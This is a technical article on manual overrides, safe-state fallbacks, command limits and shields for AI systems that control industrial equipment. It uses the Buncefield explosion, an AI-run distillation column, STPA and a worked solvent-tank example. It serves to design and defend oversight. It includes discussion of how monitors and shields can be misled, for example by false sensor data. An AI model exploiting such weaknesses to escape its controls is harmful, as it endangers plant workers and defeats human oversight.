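# Manual override and safe-state fallback for AI-assisted control

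## Control systems, safety functions and where AI comes in

Manual override and safe-state fallback are ways to take control of physical equipment away from an AI system. A *manual override* lets a person take control from the AI or cancel its command. A *safe state* is a condition of the equipment, such as a shut valve or a stopped crane, in which the risk is tolerable for as long as the condition must last. Designers define it in advance. A *fallback controller* is a simpler, better understood controller that takes over when the AI loses control. It may bring the equipment to its safe state or keep it running, but less efficiently.

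Engineers fitted railways, cranes and chemical plants with manual overrides and safe-state fallbacks long before AI. These arrangements now also have to restrain AI systems, which forecast problems in refineries, recommend settings to operators and, in a few plants, move the valves. An *AI-assisted control response* is any action on a physical process or its network that an AI system proposes, selects or carries out. The AI system's behaviour comes from training data, so nobody can check it against a written design as they would conventional control software. Adelard, a safety consultancy, discusses this difficulty throughout *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), its study for Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). Adelard thinks it very unlikely that anyone can build enough confidence in the AI component itself, so the case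 for using it has to rest mostly on the system around it.

### Control loops and safety systems

A control loop links a sensor, a controller and an actuator. On a tank, the sensor measures the liquid level, the controller compares the reading with a target and calculates a correction, and the actuator, here a valve, applies it. The level changes, the sensor takes a new reading, and the loop repeats. Many industrial loops use a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller, which computes the correction from the present error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing. Operators watch and adjust the loops through a distributed control system (DCS), a network of controllers with screens in a control room. Some plants add advanced process control (APC), software that uses a mathematical model to coordinate several loops.

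All of this keeps the plant within its normal operating limits. Keeping it within its safe operating limits is a separate job, for which Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes two devices. A trip detects that a measurement has passed a set point and acts to bring the equipment to a safe state. An interlock blocks a control action that could start a hazard, whether the command came from an operator or the control system. When an AI gives the commands, an interlock can block only the kinds of bad command its designers foresaw, while a trip responds to the state of the plant regardless of what caused it.

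*Functional safety* is the part of safety that depends on systems responding correctly to signals when needed. A concrete wall around a tank makes the site safer, but it isn't part of functional safety because it doesn't respond to signals. A *safety function* is a specific action that brings equipment to a safe state or keeps it there. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which publishes the main standards in this field, gives an example of how specific the wording should be (IEC, 2022): to prevent the rupture of a pressure vessel, a named valve should open in 2 seconds when the pressure rises to 2.6 bar. The function also has a safety integrity level, a grade from 1 to 4 for how reliably it must work.

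Process plants run their safety functions on a *safety instrumented system*, which has its own sensors, logic and actuators, separate from those of the control system. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate?* (2017), an industry group's guide, gives five reasons for this separation in the context of IEC 61511, the functional safety standard for process plants. Separation is meant to prevent common-cause failures, in which one fault disables both control and protection. It lets staff alter the control system, which they do far more often than they alter the safety system, without disturbing the protection. It also makes the safety system easier to validate and secure, and reduces the analysis needed to show that the design is sound.

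The point about alterations matters more with AI. Adelard warns that retraining a model changes its behaviour in ways that nobody can feasibly predict, and may introduce errors with no apparent connection to the intended change. If the model shared a processor with the safety functions, every retraining would be a reason to re-examine those functions. Yet plants have moved towards less separation. Older ones kept the control and safety systems apart, down to the network and the engineer's workstation. By 2017 the 61508 Association found shared networks increasingly common, and a few designs put control and safety functions in the same logic unit, where independence is harder to demonstrate.

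A separate safety layer can also be included in the design but not work once installed. The COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the account by Britain's major-hazard regulators of the 2005 explosion at a fuel depot north of London, describes a tank with both layers in place. Tank 912 was filling with petrol when its level gauge stuck at 03:05. Three alarms took their readings from that gauge, so none of them sounded. An independent high-level switch should then have closed the inlet valves, but it was inoperable because nobody had fitted the padlock needed to hold its test lever in the working position. The installers seem to have thought the padlock was an anti-tamper device. Petrol began to spill at 05:37, and over 250,000 litres had escaped by the time the vapour exploded shortly after 06:00, injuring more than 40 people.

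The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board's *Recommendations on the design and operation of fuel storage sites* (2007) calls for automatic overfill protection that is physically and electrically separate from the tank gauge. Standards at the time let most depots rely on an operator to respond to the final alarm. The Board objected that the same operator also runs the filling. An event that distracts or disables that person defeats both layers of protection at once, so a calculation that treats the layers as independent greatly underestimates the risk of a spill. The same reasoning applies to an operator who supervises an AI and is also the last line of defence against its mistakes.

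### Four levels of AI authority

How much protection an AI needs depends on what it is allowed to do. Adelard distinguishes four levels of autonomy: information, advice, limited control and full autonomy. At the first two levels, a person still carries out every action.

With *information*, the AI reports or forecasts and leaves the interpretation to the operator. Honeywell and TotalEnergies are piloting such a system at the Port Arthur refinery in Texas, on a unit that cracks heavy oil residue into lighter products and solid coke. According to BIC Magazine's *TotalEnergies pilots control room AI*, it has forecast five potential events, on average 12 minutes before the alarms. The sample is small, and the magazine calls the results preliminary. An AI that only informs can still do harm, because operators act on what they read. Adelard notes that a critical omission is much harder to spot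 than a wrong figure.

*Advice* adds a suggested action, which a person must accept before it takes effect. The chemical company Evonik described a current example in November 2026. At its sites in Marl and Antwerp, AI models trained on more than a million simulated operating scenarios recommend how to run the plant with the least energy. The recommendation appears on a dashboard and the operator decides. Steam use per unit of product fell by about 6 percent in the first applications. Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations* reports that Evonik is developing automatic transfer of the results to the plant's control systems. This would move the models up a level without changing them, and operators would lose the chance to decline a recommendation. That chance is a weaker safeguard than it seems if operators have got used to accepting whatever the dashboard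 recommends. Adelard treats such overreliance as a well-known problem and adds the opposite one, that operators who see a few early errors may ignore the AI altogether.

At *limited control* the AI acts without prior approval, but only within a narrow scope, such as setting one actuator or changing a parameter up to a fixed limit. An operator watches and can veto its actions. ENEOS Materials, a Japanese maker of synthetic rubber, lets an AI set two valves on a distillation column. A narrow output helps the safety analyst, who can list the ways it can be wrong (too high, too low) without understanding the model. Predicting when the output will be wrong is harder. Adelard points out that small amounts of noise in the input may make the output oscillate, and that engineers tend to use AI where they cannot specify the correct output for every input. This is a concern because poor specification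 was the primary cause of 44 percent of the 34 control-system incidents in a study that IEC cites, more than any other phase of the work.

*Full autonomy* means planning complex sequences of actions across several interdependent systems, with little oversight. Adelard's examples are vehicles that plan their routes and "agentic" AI, software that pursues a goal by choosing its own steps. The examples in industrial control are still small. In *From AI-assisted to AI-native Industrial Control*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent a written description of a sorting line. The agent wrote the control program, installed it on a miniature computer and ran it, with no manual intervention after the first instruction. Three coloured lights stood in for the conveyor motor, the sensor and the robot arm. Liu and colleagues stress that fixed, deterministic logic still drives the actuators,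 since they consider direct real-time control by AI too risky. Fixed logic helps with timing and repeatability, but the computer will still execute the wrong logic if the agent has written it.

Real installations do not always fit one level. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant* describes several AI agents that together control the unit where a Saudi plant strips acid gases from natural gas. The agents control more than one actuator, but their authority is limited, and the plant's safety and interlock functions remain intact underneath. Vendors' labels are a poor guide to how much authority an AI has. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) announced a system for the petrochemical company Borouge International, but a designer still has to ask which commands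 the AI may issue without a person's consent, because the word "autonomous" does not specify them.

Adelard recommends working out how to assure systems with at most limited control before attempting full autonomy, because nobody can list every sequence of actions a fully autonomous system might plan. A monitor therefore cannot distinguish safe plans from dangerous ones in advance and can only react once something has already gone wrong at the plant. For now, Adelard would confine fully autonomous systems to uses with no safety significance, or to settings where something external limits what they can do, such as an enclosed space for a robot.

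### A distillation column under AI control

The ENEOS Materials system is the best-documented case of direct AI control in a chemical plant, though most of the documentation comes from its supplier, Yokogawa. It controls a column in Yokkaichi, Japan, that purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Until 2022, operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes to hold the liquid level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible. The plant had tried and failed to automate the job with its DCS and APC.

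Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article sponsored by Yokogawa, describes how the AI took over. Engineers first built a simulator from plant data and used it to train the AI by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error towards a reward. They checked the AI's actions against their own knowledge of the process and retrained it wherever its behaviour was hard to explain. For the next six months the AI only gave advice, and operators reviewed each recommendation and typed the ones they accepted into the DCS. The AI was then given direct control of the valves, and from 17 January to 21 February 2022 it ran the column for 840 hours without a manual takeover or any product outside specification. Yokogawa (2022) announced this result as a world first. A field test of almost a year followed, and Yokogawa (2023)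 reported that ENEOS Materials had agreed to adopt the system officially.

Yoshiro Sakura, a production technology manager at ENEOS Materials, told Yokogawa's 2026 user conference that the AI was still running after more than four years in routine production, without problems related to the model. Steam use fell by about 40 percent compared with manual control.

Rule-based limits constrain the AI's commands, the plant's existing alarms and interlocks remain active, and operators can stop the AI and return to conventional DCS operation. Sakura said, "The AI model was never the only safety barrier." However, the DCS had never managed these two valves alone, so returning to it presumably means that operators make the adjustments again and that the fallback controller is largely a person. Adelard expects this to be the usual pattern, because a conventional system able to do the AI's job would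 have made the AI unnecessary.

Plant staff interviewed for Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* were relaxed about the risk, saying they could simply stop the AI if things went wrong. But one recalled that during the 35-day run, several worried operators phoned to ask whether it was all right to stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. They asked for permission even though the override was available. Four uneventful years are good evidence that the AI controls the column well, but much weaker evidence about the override, because a run without takeovers does not test it.

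Google's data-centre cooling, by contrast, used an AI in the cloud to choose settings every five minutes, and a local control system checked them against its own constraints before applying them, according to *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018). If the AI violated the safety constraints, the system switched automatically to a neutral state. Operators' commands overrode the AI's, and they could leave AI control at any time. The site's existing rules and heuristics then took over, so nobody had to work the cooling by hand. The system's present status is less clear than the Yokkaichi column's. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) still treats Google's savings as the industry's best-known benchmark, but the figure dates from 2016, when the AI only gave recommendations, and is not evidence of what runs today.

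### The worked example: a solvent tank

A much simpler plant can show how the parts of such a design fit together. An upright tank receives solvent through an inlet valve and feeds a process downstream. An AI sets the inlet valve, which gives it limited control in Adelard's sense, with one actuator and one kind of command. A separate safety valve can also stop the inflow.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
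| Floor area of the tank | 10 square metres |
| Normal level | 2.0 m |
| Level at which the tank overflows | 4.0 m |
| Level below which the downstream process suffers damage | 0.5 m |
| Greatest inflow | 3 cubic metres a minute |
| Outflow | normally 1 cubic metre a minute, but can stop |
| Closing time of the inlet control valve | 60 seconds |
| Closing time of the safety valve | 10 seconds |

The speed at which the level changes is the difference between inflow and outflow, divided by the floor area. In steady operation the AI holds the inflow at 1 cubic metre a minute, equal to the outflow, and the level stays where it is. The worst case for an overflow is a fully open inlet valve at a moment when the outflow has stopped:

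(3 − 0) ÷ 10 = 0.3 metres a minute.

The solvent has to rise 2.0 m from its normal level before it spills. At 0.3 m a minute, that takes about 6 minutes 40 seconds. If the outflow continues, the level rises by only 0.2 m a minute and the solvent takes 10 minutes to spill. A stuck level gauge, like the one at Buncefield, could start either sequence, because the AI would keep adjusting the level based on an outdated reading.

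Shutting the inlet prevents the overflow but creates a slower problem, because the normal outflow continues. The level drops by 0.1 m a minute and reaches the 0.5 m mark after 15 minutes.

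## Deciding what the AI may command

The AI on the solvent tank sends only one kind of command, a position for the inlet valve. A designer still has to decide which positions it may set, and when. To do this, the designer lists the harms to avoid and every command the AI could send, then works out what each command would do at the worst possible moment. The designer can then permit each command, limit it, require a person's approval for it or forbid it.

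An earlier question, which is easy to skip, is whether the job needs an AI at all. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre co-authored with the American agency CISA and others, advises owners to consider whether an established technology would do before they turn to a newer and more complex one. An ordinary PID controller can hold the tank's level at 2.0 m, which is all the job described so far requires, so the AI needs some further purpose, such as timing the inflow to save energy in the unit upstream.

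### Finding the unsafe commands

Older methods of hazard analysis examine how each component can fail. They work poorly on a trained model because nobody can list all the ways it might fail internally. In systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), the analyst starts from the commands instead and considers what each one would do, without needing to know why the AI would send it. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) treats safety as a problem of control, which can break down even when no component has failed.

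Analysts first list the losses that matter to the people involved. For the tank, these are injury or fire from spilled solvent, and damage to the downstream process. They then list the hazards, which are states of the system that lead to a loss under worst-case conditions around it. The tank's two hazards are a level above 4.0 m and a level below 0.5 m. A stuck gauge could cause either hazard but isn't one itself. Leveson and Thomas leave causes out at this stage because analysts who start with familiar causes tend to overlook others.

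The analyst then draws the control structure, a diagram of who commands what and what information comes back. For the tank, the operator supervises the AI, the AI positions the valve, and the gauge reports the level to both. The diagram shows that nothing measures the outflow, so the AI can detect that the outflow has stopped only from the rising level.

Once the structure is in place, the analyst goes through the four ways a command can be unsafe. The times below are measured from the normal level unless the table gives a different starting level.

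| How the command is unsafe | Example on the tank | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The AI does not send it when the situation needs it | The outflow stops and the AI leaves the inflow at 1 cubic metre a minute | Overflow in 20 minutes |
| The AI sends it when the situation makes it dangerous | The AI opens the valve fully while the outflow is stopped | Overflow in 6 minutes 40 seconds |
| | The AI shuts the valve while the outflow continues | Low-level damage after 15 minutes |
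| The AI sends it too early or too late | With the valve fully open and the outflow stopped, the AI starts closing the valve only above 3.7 m | Overflow before the valve has closed |
| The AI stops it too soon or keeps it up too long | The AI opens the valve fully to refill the tank and holds it open past 2.0 m, with the outflow running | Overflow in 10 minutes |

The 3.7 m figure comes from the control valve's closing time. The valve takes 60 seconds to close, and if the analyst cautiously assumes full flow throughout, the level rises another 0.3 m.

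Each entry includes the circumstances, because whether a command is safe depends on when it is given. For example, opening the valve fully is right at 0.6 m with the outflow running. Leveson and Thomas give the example of an aircraft's automatic brakes, which must act after touchdown and must not act during take-off.

They also insist that an existing safeguard is no reason to leave an entry out. The tank's separate safety valve could stop every overflow in the table, but the independent switch at Buncefield should have stopped the overflow there and didn't. In the last step, the analyst asks why each unsafe command might occur, or why a safe one might have no effect. For example, the gauge might stick, the training data might not include a stopped outflow, or the valve might jam. Each reason leads to a design requirement.

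Filtering the AI's commands does not protect against the AI failing to act. If the outflow stops and the AI does not react, there is no bad command to block, and only a safeguard that responds to the level itself will help. Designers of AI systems may overlook this case because they often think of safety as filtering the model's output.

The table identifies dangerous commands but doesn't show how often a particular AI would send them. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) address this in *RL-STPA* by adding tests. They trained a simulated delivery drone by reinforcement learning, divided its mission into phases and listed unsafe actions for the phase in which it avoids obstacles. They then tested the drone at different wind speeds. It got past the obstacle every time in still air and at 2.25 metres a second, 95 percent of the time at 4.5, 55 percent at 9 and 40 percent at 18. They concluded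 that it was safe to deploy in winds of up to 4.5 metres a second, among obstacles that do not vary in size.

Turning test results into an operating limit is the useful part of this work, but the limit looks generous. At that limit, the drone failed one time in 20. Even in still air, it sometimes passed closer to the tree than the required 0.25 m, and the success rate did not count these passes as failures. The 20 successes in 20 windless flights are also statistically compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14 percent. For the tank, a designer would want thousands of simulated runs in which the outflow stops at different tank levels and inflow rates, and would set the limits well inside the region where the AI starts to fail.

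Leveson and Thomas describe their four categories as provably complete, and they are, but the analyst still has to think of the circumstances. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA to AI coding agents inside a generic AI company and warned that different analysts could plausibly produce different sets of hazards from the same sources. Operators who have cleaned, started up and repaired the tank should therefore go through the table as well. Adelard also wants owners to decide in advance what will trigger a repeat of the analysis. Retraining the AI is an obvious trigger.

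### Three grounds for accepting the risk

After listing the dangerous commands, the designer has to argue that the plant is safe despite them. Adelard's report for the ONR sets out three claims that such an argument can use: the plant can tolerate the AI's failures, other components prevent those failures from causing harm, or the AI reduces other risks by more than it adds. Most installations will need different claims for different hazards.

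The tolerance claim is that the plant carries on normally whatever the AI outputs. It is attractive because nobody has to judge whether the AI is right. To support the claim, the designer has to know the complete range of outputs and show that all of them are safe. Something other than the AI's training must set the bounds, such as ordinary software that caps the value or a mechanical stop that keeps a valve from opening too far. If the AI sets several parameters, every combination has to be safe. Six valves with ten positions each have a million combinations, not counting the order in which the valves move. This is why Adelard thinks the claim is feasible only for simple outputs or physically confined systems.

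The tank shows that a simple output is not always enough. If a cap holds the inflow to 1.5 cubic metres a minute and the outflow stops, the level rises by 0.15 m a minute and the solvent spills after 13 minutes 20 seconds instead of 6 minutes 40 seconds. A lower cap would delay the spill further, but any inflow above zero eventually fills the tank while the outflow is stopped, and zero inflow drains it while the outflow runs, so no valve position is safe indefinitely. Supporting the tolerance claim would require a change to the tank itself, such as an overflow pipe that can return 3 cubic metres a minute to the supply, and even that would not prevent a low level.

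Adelard observes that a random number generator held within the same bounds would be just as safe, so the designer also has to show that the AI does the job better than the alternatives.

The prevention claim needs evidence that something will detect the dangerous command or its effects early enough, and that the recovery works. A monitor can watch the AI's inputs, internal state or outputs. It can rarely determine the correct output, but it can check whether the plant is still inside a boundary. On the tank, the designer would have to choose a level at which the safety valve shuts, and show that the valve's 10-second closing time is short enough and that its sensor does not share a fault with the AI's gauge.

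British regulators expect owners to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable", the point where the cost of reducing them further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. In Adelard's example, an AI spares an operator exposure to radiation. The trade-off claim holds if the AI's failures do little harm and recovering from them is no more dangerous than the original task. It fails if someone has to enter a contaminated area to retrieve the machine. Slightly better performance on some inputs is unlikely to be enough to support the claim, and frequent spurious trips could cancel the benefit.

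Adelard measures the benefit by the hazards removed or the risk reduced, so energy savings alone would not support this claim. For an AI that saves energy on the solvent tank, the safety argument about overflow must rely almost entirely on prevention.

### Limits, approval and pre-approved procedures

With that settled, the designer can sort the tank's commands. The following allocation is one reasonable choice.

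| Decision | Command |
|---|---|
| Permit | Any reduction in inflow, including full closure, with an alarm to the operator if the valve shuts |
| Limit | Increases up to 1.5 cubic metres a minute, in steps of at most 0.25, with a minute between steps |
| Require approval | An inflow above 1.5 cubic metres a minute, for example to refill the tank after a shutdown |
| Forbid | Any increase while the level reads 3.0 m or more, any opening after the safety valve has shut, and any change to these rules |

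Whoever designs the safety valve should still plan for an overflow in 6 minutes 40 seconds, because the software that enforces the cap can fail and the inlet valve can jam open.

Hard limits like these can involve much more than a maximum value. *Narrow and Deep* (2026) describes a large language model (LLM) agent that may change settings on a real air-handling plant of the kind used for industrial dry rooms. All its commands pass through one piece of code, which checks whether the setting is on the list for that run, whether the value is in range and whether a person has recently changed anything on the plant. The code then limits the size of each step and the total change, both per hour and overall, and enforces a waiting time. After writing the new value, it reads the value back. It records all commands, including those it refuses. The limits on total change matter because a series of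 small, acceptable steps can add up to a dangerous change. The check for recent human changes can keep the agent from immediately undoing an operator's work.

An assessor can test such code without understanding the AI, which is a large advantage. But most of the limits apply to the command regardless of the plant's state. *OperAItor* (2026), a study of LLM agents that operate a simulated chemical process, points out that a command within its permitted range can still push the amount of material in a vessel further in the wrong direction or hasten a trip. For the tank, an inflow of 1 cubic metre a minute is normal, but it causes an overflow in 20 minutes once the outflow stops. Rejecting every command doesn't solve the problem, because it also removes the chance of recovery.

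*OperAItor* compares checking only that the interface can carry out a command with four stricter arrangements: review by another LLM, prediction with a digital twin (a simulation of the plant), fixed admissibility rules, and those rules combined with a projection of the consequences. Review by another LLM looks like the weakest safety evidence of the four, since both models may miss the same errors. *From Detection to Action* (2026) combines simulation with fixed rules and adds a deadline. If a proposal breaks a rule, the software returns the specific violation to the AI so it can try again. If the AI doesn't produce a safe plan by the deadline, the safety system takes over.

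Human approval draws on knowledge that no rule contains, but it takes time. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, would require it for decisions with severe consequences, such as how to restore service after an outage. They would let the AI act alone, within fixed safety constraints, to balance load on a power grid within milliseconds. The Australian Cyber Security Centre is more cautious, advising owners to limit AI's active control without a human in the loop. It says LLMs "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions. The frequency of commands matters as much as their speed. If the tank's AI needed approval to adjust the valve every minute, the operator would face 60 requests an hour and would soon accept them without looking. Approval is more useful for a rare command, such as a refill at full flow.

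With a pre-approved procedure, people make the judgement earlier, when they are under less pressure. Engineers define the action, its parameters and the conditions for its use, and test it before the AI can select it. However, a procedure only covers situations that someone foresaw. *SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026) takes a similar approach to automated cyber defences, sorting them by asset, time window, data sensitivity and type of action, with dual approval for high-impact ones.

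### A catalogue of safe actions

*Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks* (Ghanem, 2026) presents the most detailed design of this kind. Operational technology means the computers and networks that run physical equipment. Ghanem's AI adjusts the cyber defences around the physical process but does not control the process itself. For example, it records more network traffic or requires stronger authentication as signs of an attack accumulate.

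The AI can choose only actions listed in a catalogue. Each entry specifies the equipment affected, the security benefit, the side effects on operations, the approval required, the maximum duration, how to reverse the action and which records to keep. For example, an entry could allow extra passive logging on one named gateway for 30 minutes. An instruction to block suspicious traffic can be included only if it specifies the protocol, the endpoints, the duration and who approves it.

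Between the AI and the plant sits a shield, a separate check that the AI's training cannot alter. Its logic fits on one line:

executed action = π(b) if Σ(π(b), b) = 1, and otherwise a_safe

Here b is the current estimate of the site's condition, including the probability that an attacker has got in. π(b) is the action the AI proposes from b, and Σ is the shield's check, which gives 1 if the action is acceptable. If it isn't, the system carries out a_safe, a designated fallback such as leaving the defences as they are. The shield blocks active scanning of fragile controllers, unauthorised changes to safety instrumented systems and anything that would delay control traffic beyond a set threshold. The AI is also penalised for unsafe proposals during training, but Ghanem does not rely on this, because a penalty discourages unsafe actions without preventing them.

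The formula also shows a possible weakness. The shield is independent of the AI's choice, but its check uses the same estimate b, so false sensor data that corrupts b could mislead both the AI and the shield. A fixed ban on touching safety systems would still hold, but a rule that applies only during an emergency might fail if the estimate did not show the emergency.

Ghanem tested the design on a simulated precision-manufacturing site with 120 employees and 74 networked assets, including 12 programmable controllers. In each of 1,000 episodes, an AI-assisted attacker gathered information, stole a password by phishing, opened a remote session and tried to reprogram a controller. Ghanem compared the AI with the site's existing fixed defences, stronger fixed defences, and simple rules that tighten security when a reading crosses a threshold.

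| Defence | Attacks that affected the process | Mean time to detection | Mean time to containment | False positives per day | Burden (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing fixed defences | 24.7% | 196 min | 310 min | 9 | 22 |
| Stronger fixed defences | 13.1% | 134 min | 220 min | 13 | 31 |
| Threshold rules | 7.1% | 86 min | 145 min | 22 | 44 |
| Ghanem's AI | 3.3% | 51 min | 90 min | 11 | 36 |

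The burden index combines storage, computing, added network delay and analysts' workload. Compared with threshold rules, the AI let through fewer than half as many attacks and raised half as many false positives, because it waited for several weak signals to agree.

These numbers are much stronger evidence for the AI's choice of actions than for the shield. All four defences obeyed the same hard safety constraints, so the comparison cannot show what would have happened without those constraints. The simulation also assumes reliable data from the gateways and the engineering workstation, and a training set that represents the attacks well. A real intruder might interfere with both. Ghanem recommends that less mature sites use the system only for advice. At more mature sites, automation should begin with passive, reversible actions such as extra logging. High-impact actions should still need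 approval unless the site has authorised them in advance for a specific emergency.

### Confirmed commands at CERN

At CERN, the particle physics laboratory, the Fast Interaction Trigger detector times the collisions in the ALICE experiment. Without it, ALICE cannot record physics data. In *Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup*, Mermer, Muszyński and colleagues (2025) propose giving the detector's operators an LLM assistant that diagnoses faults from live measurements and approved documents. In the pilot, the assistant has read-only access. Later it would offer "Quick Commands", which are pre-approved procedures with bounded parameters, such as resetting a particular group of circuit boards under known safe conditions.

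The assistant would never start one of these commands itself. It would propose the command with a written justification and a preview of the low-level operations, and an operator with the right role would have to confirm it. Conventional software would then check the detector's state and block the command if, for instance, the beam was in an unexpected condition. This check is needed because the operator could easily approve a command that was safe when proposed but no longer is. The operator needs the preview to see what the command will actually do, because LLMs write persuasive explanations for wrong answers.

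Mermer and colleagues present an evaluation plan but no results, so whether operators would read the preview is still unknown. They plan to measure how long diagnosis takes, ask operators about workload and trust, and have them grade each suggestion. They also hope to see fewer manual interventions per shift, but a drop could mean either that the detector runs better or that operators no longer step in when they should.

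### The price of tight limits

Critics can fairly ask why anyone would install a sophisticated AI and then forbid it to do anything surprising. Adelard accepts much of this criticism. Narrow outputs are easier to monitor but reduce the AI's benefit, and confining an AI to inputs that engineers have already tested would remove much of its ability to extrapolate.

How much an owner loses by restricting the AI depends on how the AI benefits the plant. At Yokkaichi, it cut steam use by about 40 percent while setting two valves under rule-based limits, so narrow authority did not prevent a large saving. Restrictions are harder to choose for an AI that helps a plant recover from faults, because the command needed may be one that nobody would normally allow. In the tank example, the cap doubles the time to overflow, but with the outflow running, refilling the tank from 1.0 m to 2.0 m takes 20 minutes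 instead of 5.

Better checking can recover some of what the limits take away. Adelard thinks that even an AI with a high failure rate may be justifiable where conventional software can verify each proposal before use, since only one proposal has to be good. A designer can also let the limit vary with the state of the plant. If the tank's level is 1.0 m, the inlet is fully open and the outflow has stopped, the solvent takes 10 minutes to spill, which is longer than in the original worst case. The designer could therefore permit full inflow below 1.0 m without approval. With the outflow running, a refill from 0.5 m to 2.0 m would then take 22 minutes 30 seconds, compared with 30 minutes under the cap and 7 minutes 30 seconds at full flow throughout. Unlike the fixed cap, however, this rule depends on an accurate level gauge. If the gauge stuck at 0.9 m, the relaxed limit would let the AI keep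 the valve fully open until the tank overflowed.

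## Choosing the safe state

Limits on the AI's commands make trouble less likely, but the designer still has to decide what the equipment should do once the AI loses control. Switching off is the right choice for a bench saw, but if an insulin pump stops, the blood sugar of a person with type 1 diabetes starts to rise and can become dangerous within hours. Shutting the solvent tank's inlet is only partly safe, because it prevents an overflow but lets the level drop.

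Taking control from the AI and stopping the equipment are also separate decisions. On the tank, for example, a designer can take control of the valve away from the AI and leave the valve half open. In *ARC-2*, Eide and Holt (2026) build this distinction into their proposed shutdown procedure for autonomous robots.

### What the equipment can do

Removing power suits equipment that comes to rest without help and needs no energy to stay there. It works even when every computer has failed, but the result depends on the hardware. Many valves have a spring that closes or opens them when their power or air supply fails, and the designer has to choose which. If the tank's inlet valve springs shut, operators have 15 minutes before the level gets too low. If it springs open and the same power cut stops the pump that empties the tank, solvent spills after 6 minutes 40 seconds. Cutting power can also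 disable cooling or brakes, which is one reason why machinery standards define several categories of emergency stop. Shutting down at the first sign of trouble also makes it easy for an attacker to stop the plant.

Holding the last command works for short interruptions, such as a network link that drops out for a few seconds. In steady running, the last command was an inflow of 1 cubic metre a minute, equal to the outflow, so the level stays at 2.0 m until the outflow changes. But if the link fails while the AI is making an adjustment, the last command may have been the capped maximum of 1.5 cubic metres a minute. The level then rises by 0.05 m a minute and the tank overflows after 40 minutes, or much sooner if the outflow also stops. Holding makes no sense when the AI has lost control because of a bad command, since the valve would hold that command.

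A preset value removes the dependence on the last command, and for the tank a designer can calculate a good one. Suppose the level gauge fails at 2.0 m and nobody knows whether the outflow is still running. The tank has room for another 20 cubic metres before it overflows, and it can lose 15 before it reaches the minimum. With an inflow of *q* cubic metres a minute, the times in minutes are:

time to overflow, if the outflow has stopped = 20 ÷ *q*

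time to the minimum, if the outflow continues = 15 ÷ (1 − *q*)

With the inlet shut, low-level damage could occur in 15 minutes, and with an inflow of 1, the tank could overflow in 20. The two times are equal when *q* is about 0.57, at 35 minutes, more than twice as long as with the inlet shut. A solvent spill can injure people, whereas a low level damages only the downstream process, so a cautious designer would probably choose 0.5, which gives 40 minutes before an overflow and 30 before low-level damage. This setting suits only a tank that starts near 2.0 m. At 3.4 m, an inflow of 0.5 could cause an overflow in 12 minutes, so shutting the inlet is better.

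All of these options leave the valve in a fixed position, so the level can drift. An ordinary PID controller corrects the drift and can keep the tank at 2.0 m as long as the gauge and valve work, so it is the best choice when only the AI has failed. It doesn't help if the gauge is stuck, because it would act on the same false reading as the AI. This option also requires a conventional controller, which was available for Google's cooling system but not for the two valves at Yokkaichi.

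An operator may know things that no controller can measure, such as that a colleague is working on the outlet pipe. But handing control to the operator does not put the equipment in any particular state. The tank continues as before until the operator acts, so one of the other options must be in place during the handover, and the handover is safe only for as long as that option is. Handover becomes dangerous when the operator is busy or when many machines need help at once.

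Sometimes the AI can stay in charge with reduced function. National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives the example of a vehicle whose cameras cannot identify an object 100 m ahead. The vehicle should slow down and move closer, which would gain more information than stopping at once and may let it recognise the object. It should also keep well clear of anything unfamiliar that might move. Reduced operation can last for days if the remaining functions are sound, but it leaves a suspect component in control. The National Academies also warn that if a system uses machine learning to detect whether it is still within its design conditions, the detector will make mistakes of its own. On the tank, the designer could withdraw the AI's permission to increase the inflow. That would stop the AI from making a bad situation worse, but the tank could still overflow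 if the outflow stopped and the AI failed to react.

### A time limit and a next step

How long a safe state stays safe depends on how far the equipment is from each hazard and how fast it is moving towards it:

time limit = the smallest value of (distance to a hazard ÷ speed towards it)

With the inlet shut and the outflow running, only the low level matters. From 2.0 m, the limit is (2.0 − 0.5) ÷ 0.1 = 15 minutes. It rises to 29 minutes if the inlet shuts at 3.4 m, and falls to 5 minutes if it shuts at 1.0 m, in the middle of a refill. "Inlet shut" is therefore an incomplete description of a safe state, because an operator with 29 minutes can go and look at the valve, but one with 5 probably can't.

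If a system in a safe state is still moving toward a harmful limit, that state needs a time limit and a next step that finishes before the harmful limit is reached. For example, after a tank's inlet shuts, the next step could be an orderly shutdown of the downstream process. If the tank would reach its low limit in 15 minutes and the shutdown takes 6, the shutdown has to begin within 9. Once the inflow and outflow have both stopped, the level stays constant, and the tank can wait until someone has found the fault. Every sequence of safe states should end in a stable condition like this.

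Alternatively, the inlet can reopen. One of the AI's rules forbids any opening after the safety valve has shut, so in that case an operator or the PID controller has to reopen the inlet, and the design has to specify which. Otherwise, a rule that prevents an overflow will cause the low-level damage 15 or 29 minutes later.

### A row for each mode and fault

The right first action on the tank depends on the level, the fault and whether the outflow is running. The designer can record these actions in a table with a row for each operating mode and fault. To fill in a row, the designer assumes the worst state for anything nobody can measure after the fault, calculates the time limit for each available action, and picks the action that leaves enough time for a next step. The table below shows the results for the tank, assuming an inlet valve that springs shut and an electric pump on the outlet.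 It ignores the minute or less that the valves take to move.

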